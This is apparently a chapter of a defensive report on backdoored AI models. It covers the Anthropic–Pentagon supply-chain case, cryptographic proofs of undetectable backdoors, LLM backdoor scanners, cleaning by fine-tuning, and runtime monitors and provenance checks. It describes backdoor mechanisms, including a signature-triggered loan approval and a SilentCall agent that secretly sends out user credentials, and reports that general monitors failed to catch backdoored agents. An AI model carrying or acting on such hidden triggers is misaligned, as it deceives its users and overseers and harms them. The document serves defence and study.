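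Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a backdoor for image models that stays inactive until the victim adapts the model by prompt learning, which typically trains a small addition to the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In one test, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time before adaptation, the same as for a clean model, and close to 99% of the time afterwards. Six published defences classified most of the poisoned models as clean, and two of them, Neural Cleanse and ABS, did so for all six models they were given. A user who scans the model only on download would be testing it before the backdoor could act.

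It can be hard to tell whether somebody planted a behaviour. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote insecure code 19% of the time when the prompt contained nothing politically sensitive, and 27% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This resembles a backdoor with "Tibet" as its trigger, but CrowdStrike thought it was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line. The weights alone would probably not reveal DeepSeek's intentions, and the case could reasonably be recorded in a database as poisoning, bias or an ordinary defect.

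None of this is evidence that hidden backdoors are common. Criminals who want passwords can get them with malware, as the attackers on Hugging Face tried to do, and have little reason to learn how to plant backdoors in a model's weights. An intelligence agency might be more patient, and its successful attacks would be less likely to appear in a public database.

### The supplier as a suspect: Anthropic and the Pentagon

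Avoiding models from unknown uploaders on Hugging Face does not protect users if the supplier is the attacker. In 2026, two US courts considered whether a supplier's influence over its own model could make it a security risk.

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's language model for national security customers, since March 2025. It later insisted on being free to use the model for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon's reasons included Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

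The parties argued largely about when Anthropic has this ability. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company told the appeals court it has no "kill switch" and cannot see or control a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The company added that the Pentagon can test models before using them. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the point about access, stating in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access after deployment. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only the government's claim that it could not trust the company. The court struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

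"Backdoor access" here means a way to reach the model after delivery. A backdoor in the weights does not require such access, because the supplier can plant it before delivery and the trigger can arrive as ordinary input.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could influence future versions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he also thought it reasonable to worry that a defence system might "fail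 to engage", because Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its restrictions through training. The law covers anybody who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the motive does not matter, and said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", limit "manipulate" to subversive and deceptive acts, and that Congress had not meant to penalise a contractor for openly enforcing its restrictions.

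The majority is largely right about what a supplier can do. Whoever trains the next version of a model can change its weights before delivery, and the testing Anthropic offered as reassurance can miss a backdoor. But every supplier of a trained model has the same power, so it can't explain why the Pentagon should exclude one supplier and keep the others. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer similarly objects that the mere ability to manipulate a product could make almost any contractor a risk.

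The evidence specific to Anthropic concerned its stated restrictions and some refusals. In the California case, the government repeatedly cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov. The court found that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. Neither court found that Anthropic had planted a backdoor. A restriction that the supplier writes into the contract is nearly the opposite of a backdoor, because a backdoor works only while the victim is unaware of it.

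On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided, so the Pentagon could continue to exclude Claude.

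## What a defender can do against an attacker who set the weights

The Pentagon dealt with its doubts about Anthropic by excluding the company's model. A defender who wants to keep using a suspect model can instead test it, clean it or limit what it can do. Many of these methods require something besides the weights, and a hostile supplier may withhold or falsify it.

### What the defender holds

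| What the bank has | What this allows | If the attacker supplied the model |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Measuring accuracy, monitoring outputs | Still possible |
| The weights | Scanning for traces of a backdoor | Still possible |
| A trusted earlier copy | Comparing or blending the two sets of weights | Possible only if the attacker altered somebody else's model |
| Its own clean data | Fine-tuning, learning what normal behaviour looks like | Still possible |
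| The full training record | Filtering the data, retraining, tracing who added the poison | Missing, or impossible to trust |

A user of PoisonGPT could have compared it with the original GPT-J, which was public. This comparison is impossible for a model that a hostile supplier trained from scratch, because no clean copy exists.

The bank can't rely on filtering out dotted 1s with the label 9 either, because a hostile supplier could withhold the training data or send a clean dataset that it didn't use for training. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that defenders should never count on having the training data, because an attacker can delete the poisoned examples afterwards. If the attacker edited the weights by hand, there were never any poisoned examples.

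Losing the option to filter training data is serious, because a data filter did best in the hardest tests that Abad and colleagues ran. They tried 16 defences against five attacks in more than 3,000 experiments. On ImageNet, a filter called Metasift cut the attack success rate to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%. Every other defence either left the backdoor working or ruined the model. NAD works on finished models, so a downloader could use it. It was the best defence overall on an easier set of small images, but the attack still succeeded about 25% of the time on conventional image networks. On ImageNet, NAD severely reduced accuracy.

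Metasift was not always reliable, since it stopped one subtle attack on the small images only by reducing accuracy to single digits. All five attacks used poisoned data, so the experiments show little about hand-edited weights.

Published results look better partly because the tests are easier. More than 73% of the papers in the survey used one of two simple image datasets, and only about 20% used ImageNet. About 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence, which is much more than the survey's introduction suggests.

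### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests would help a defender, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that there are backdoors no efficient test can detect. One theorem covers a defender who can only query the model, and another covers a defender who can also read the weights.

The theorem about queries uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can compute a signature $\sigma$ for any message $m$. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid one. Snoogle, the dishonest supplier of the bank's loan classifier, treats a few details of each application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, as a possible signature of the rest. If $h$ is the honest classifier, Snoogle delivers

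$$\tilde h(m,\sigma)=\begin{cases}\text{approve} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m,\\ h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The two classifiers can differ only on applications with a valid signature. Suppose signatures are 256 bits long and each application has one valid signature. If the bank tried a billion billion random applications, its chance of finding one with a valid signature would be about 1 in $10^{59}$. Because the signature scheme is secure, no efficient method does meaningfully better. Even a collection of signed applications would not help the bank forge another.

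The signature-based backdoor works for any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), an assumption that most of modern cryptography also depends on. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. A bank with the weights might notice the check, although it still could not find an input that triggers it. So the theorem is a good reason for the bank to insist on receiving the weights.

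The other theorem shows that the weights may not be enough. It concerns random Fourier feature models, which have one hidden layer of cosines:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i\cos\left(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\right)\right).$$

In the agreed algorithm, the developer draws the $g_i$ at random and trains only the $w_i$. Snoogle runs this algorithm on the agreed data, but draws the $g_i$ from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to an application then shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Because $\cos(\theta+\pi)=-\cos\theta$, the sum changes sign and a refusal becomes an approval.

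The bank would have to solve a problem at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which much post-quantum cryptography relies on, to tell these $g_i$ from honest ones. If those lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even one that uses all the weights and training data. But the same key works on every application, so a bank that obtained the versions of one application from before and after Snoogle's change could subtract one from the other and recover the key.

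The proof covers a network far simpler than a chatbot, with a random, untrained first layer. Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar result for one-layer ReLU networks under a different assumption. Later work, such as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), extends results of this kind to a large class of deep networks.

The theorems prove that a skilled supplier could plant a backdoor of this kind, but not how many real backdoors are like this. A scanner could still catch nearly every backdoor in use. But the theorems mean that the bank cannot treat a clean scan as proof that an untrusted supplier was honest.

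### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes defences that remove a backdoor without detecting it. It compares them to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there were none. The method comes from research in the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. A defender who wants 37 + 45 can pick a random number, say 20, and ask for 37 + 20, then 45 − 20, then the sum of the two answers, 57 + 25 = 82. Each question is random by itself, so if an attacker has corrupted the answer to 37 + 45, the defender almost never asks that question. If the three errors are independent, one attempt fails about 39% of the time. Repeating it 101 times with new random numbers and taking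 the majority answer reduces this to about 1%.

The trick works because addition lets a user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar guarantees for models when the true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The defender only needs to query the model, and sometimes needs a few correctly labelled examples. The guarantees hold for any malicious model that is accurate on average, which the defender can check.

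These conditions concern the task, so the supplier cannot tamper with them. Nobody has shown that reading handwriting or answering customers' questions satisfies them. The bank might be able to use the method for a simple credit score, but not for its cheque reader or chatbot. Goldwasser and colleagues call the results preliminary.

The guarantee holds even when the attacker chooses the input, so it complements the guarantee by Christiano and colleagues, which requires the trigger to be random.

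Averaging a model's answers over slightly noisy copies of the input is simpler and applies to more tasks. Goldwasser and colleagues found in 2022 that this neutralises a backdoor only if the attacker's change to the input is small compared with the noise. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the model less accurate. The assessment in the 2024 paper is more pessimistic, because all the noisy copies lie close to the suspect input, where a malicious model may also be wrong.

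### Scanning language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that needs only the model's files. It works because language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples that planted a backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and samples its output under 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned examples that contain the trigger.

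The scanner then collects strings that recur in these outputs and adds each one to ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the question, produce more predictable text and depart from its usual answer. The scanner ranks the strings by these effects and checks whether any of the top ten changes the model's behaviour. Part of a trigger is often enough, so the scanner does not have to recover it exactly. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

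In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code when triggered. It flagged none of 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but with so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. Even a rate of 1% would produce 10,000 false alarms in a repository of a million clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two earlier scanners, which did worse than their original papers had reported.

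Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports tests of a backdoor scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. All of the models had learned the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't show how well the scanner would work on weights edited by hand. The paper recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

Researchers disagree about whether a defender must know what to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft assume no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Hughes and colleagues think this cannot work in general, because a model contains countless harmless rules of the same form as a backdoor. For example, "Respond Spanish:" at the start of a prompt changes the language of the answer. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the last step of the Microsoft scanner measures either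 how similar the answers are or how insecure the code is. A bank worried about a different harm would have to know what that harm was in order to write a new measure for it.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 backdoored models for testing defenders' tools. In its setup, the defender has the weights and knows the feared behaviour, but has no training data or trusted copy of the model and does not know whether the model is poisoned. In the first experiments, two methods that search for prompts causing the behaviour never recovered the planted trigger, and instead found other phrases that bypassed the model's refusals. Another method, which also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights behind refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

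A scanner can be useful without finding a working trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method whose top results for one model were phrases about being deployed. The actual trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". None of the phrases activated the backdoor, but an investigator would have known from them where to look next.

Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. A defender who rejected only the "backdoored" models would have accepted the fifth, and rejecting the "suspicious" ones as well would have meant rejecting all 22. Tanveer used these models while developing the scanner, so it may do worse on new ones.

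### Cleaning a model by further training

Fine-tuning is an obvious precaution for a bank that has the weights and some clean data. Boisvert and colleagues tested it on AI agents that leaked users' information when triggered. For a benchmark that simulates customer service, they fine-tuned the agents on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples. For a web-browsing benchmark, they used the original poisoned dataset with every poisoned example removed. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on customer service and 100% of the time on browsing.

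Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. Three passes through 200 clean tasks raised an agent's success at customer service from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate barely changed, going from 99.7% to 99.6%. The training rewarded the agent for completing tasks and never included the trigger, so it did nothing to discourage the leak.

The backdoors in the fine-tuning tests may have been unusually durable because so much of the data used to plant them was poisoned (50% of the customer service examples and 25% of the browsing examples). Other backdoors have been less durable. Most of the effect in BadNets disappeared when the user retrained the sign reader, and replications of *Sleeper Agents* gave mixed results. Clean fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor, but a bank that doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the backdoor is gone.

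In theory, a supplier can make fine-tuning useless. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes its weights. A bank that was teaching the model a new task would notice, because the model would learn nothing.

Other methods target the backdoor more directly. Rachapudi and colleagues train the suspect model on some additional data and then make it unlearn that data, which they found also removes older backdoors. They report an attack success rate of about 1% afterwards, with clean accuracy of about 99%. The method requires no knowledge of the trigger or its effect, but the defender must have a clean model, because the test for whether a model needs cleaning compares how easily it and a clean model learn a new backdoor. They tested the method only on backdoors planted by supervised fine-tuning,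 not on edited weights or corrupted RLHF.

Several other cleaning methods blend the suspect weights with those of clean models, or train the suspect model to imitate a clean one. These methods make more sense when the trusted model is older or less capable than the suspect one, because a defender whose trusted model already did the job could use that instead.

### Watching and restricting the running model

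A defender can also leave the weights alone and check what the model does. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends out the user's credentials whenever the system date is in 2026, while replying to the user as usual. Filtering the input would not help, since the trigger is an ordinary date. But the agent has to issue a command to send the credentials, and a separate program can inspect that command without access to the weights or the training data.

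General-purpose monitors have done poorly at stopping backdoor attacks. Boisvert and colleagues tried two of them on agents that had learned a backdoor from poisoned web pages and tools. On customer service tasks, the attack succeeded every time, with or without a monitor. On browsing tasks, it succeeded 92% of the time with no monitor, 85% with one monitor and 93% with the other.

In tests, a detector that learns the model's normal internal activity and flags departures from it caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer service tasks and all harmless browsing tasks. If 1% of 10,000 customer service tasks were attacks, the detector would raise about 9,700 alarms, of which 100 would be real. It had learned what was normal mostly from general examples of tool use, so it flagged ordinary airline bookings as abnormal.

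Fixed limits on the agent's actions are more dependable, because they do not require anyone to recognise an attack. If the network lets the agent contact only the bank's own servers, it cannot send credentials elsewhere, whatever its weights are. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* compares several arrangements in this way. A backdoored chatbot without tools cannot delete its users' files, though it may still mislead them. An agent confined to an isolated workspace can destroy only the contents of that workspace, which the owner can restore from a backup. For the cheque reader, the bank could have a person check every large payment. That would stop a payment of 90,000 on a cheque for 10,000, though probably not one of 900 on a cheque for 100.

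### Hashes, signatures and training records

Provenance measures help the bank establish where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Unlike scanning, they work even against backdoors that no test can find, but only if the attacker tampered with the model after it left an honest supplier and before it reached the bank.

Tanveer points out that the value of a hash check depends on where the expected hash came from, since an attacker who uploads a tampered model can publish a matching hash beside it. The bank is better protected if it records the hash of a version it has already examined and refuses any other.

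Publishers can sign a model with tools such as Sigstore, using the same kind of cryptography that Snoogle used to hide its backdoor. A valid signature shows who released the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the publisher was honest.

Signatures also stop matching when someone legitimately changes the file. Public repositories contain many merged, rounded and converted versions of popular models, and an attacker could add a backdoor while making any of these changes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore argues that users should trust only an exact file with a history that others can reproduce. For example, if a conversion always gives the same result, the bank can repeat it on the signed original and compare hashes.

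Safe file formats such as safetensors prevent a model file from running code when the defender loads it, but the weights can still contain a backdoor.

A training record lists the data, code and settings that produced a model. It can help an honest supplier find out how the model was poisoned, but a dishonest supplier can falsify it. A possible cryptographic remedy is for the supplier to prove mathematically that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. This proof is not quite enough to rule out the random Fourier feature backdoor, which the supplier plants by tampering only with the algorithm's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply those numbers, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

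Such proofs require considerably more computation than the training itself. They are also better suited to a supplier that only rents out computers. If the bank is paying for expertise, the supplier chooses the training algorithm, so a proof that it ran that algorithm correctly is much less reassuring.

| Measure | Routes it closes | Routes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a version already examined | Files replaced through a stolen or abandoned account, edits in the bank's own model store | A model that was malicious when the bank examined it |
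| Signature, checked with a key from a trusted source | Files replaced by anyone without the secret key | A hostile supplier, an insider who can sign, a stolen key |
| File format without code | Malware that runs on loading | Any change to the weights |
| Signed and repeatable conversions | Tampering by a conversion service | A malicious original |
| Training record | Some poisoning by outsiders, if the supplier is honest | A supplier who falsifies the record |
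| Proof of training, with independent random numbers | Tampering by a company hired to run an agreed training job | Poison in the agreed data, a supplier who chooses the algorithm |

The table omits lookalike accounts because stopping them depends on the user. Mithril could have validly signed PoisonGPT with its own key, and only a user who checked the signature against EleutherAI's key would have noticed the mismatch.
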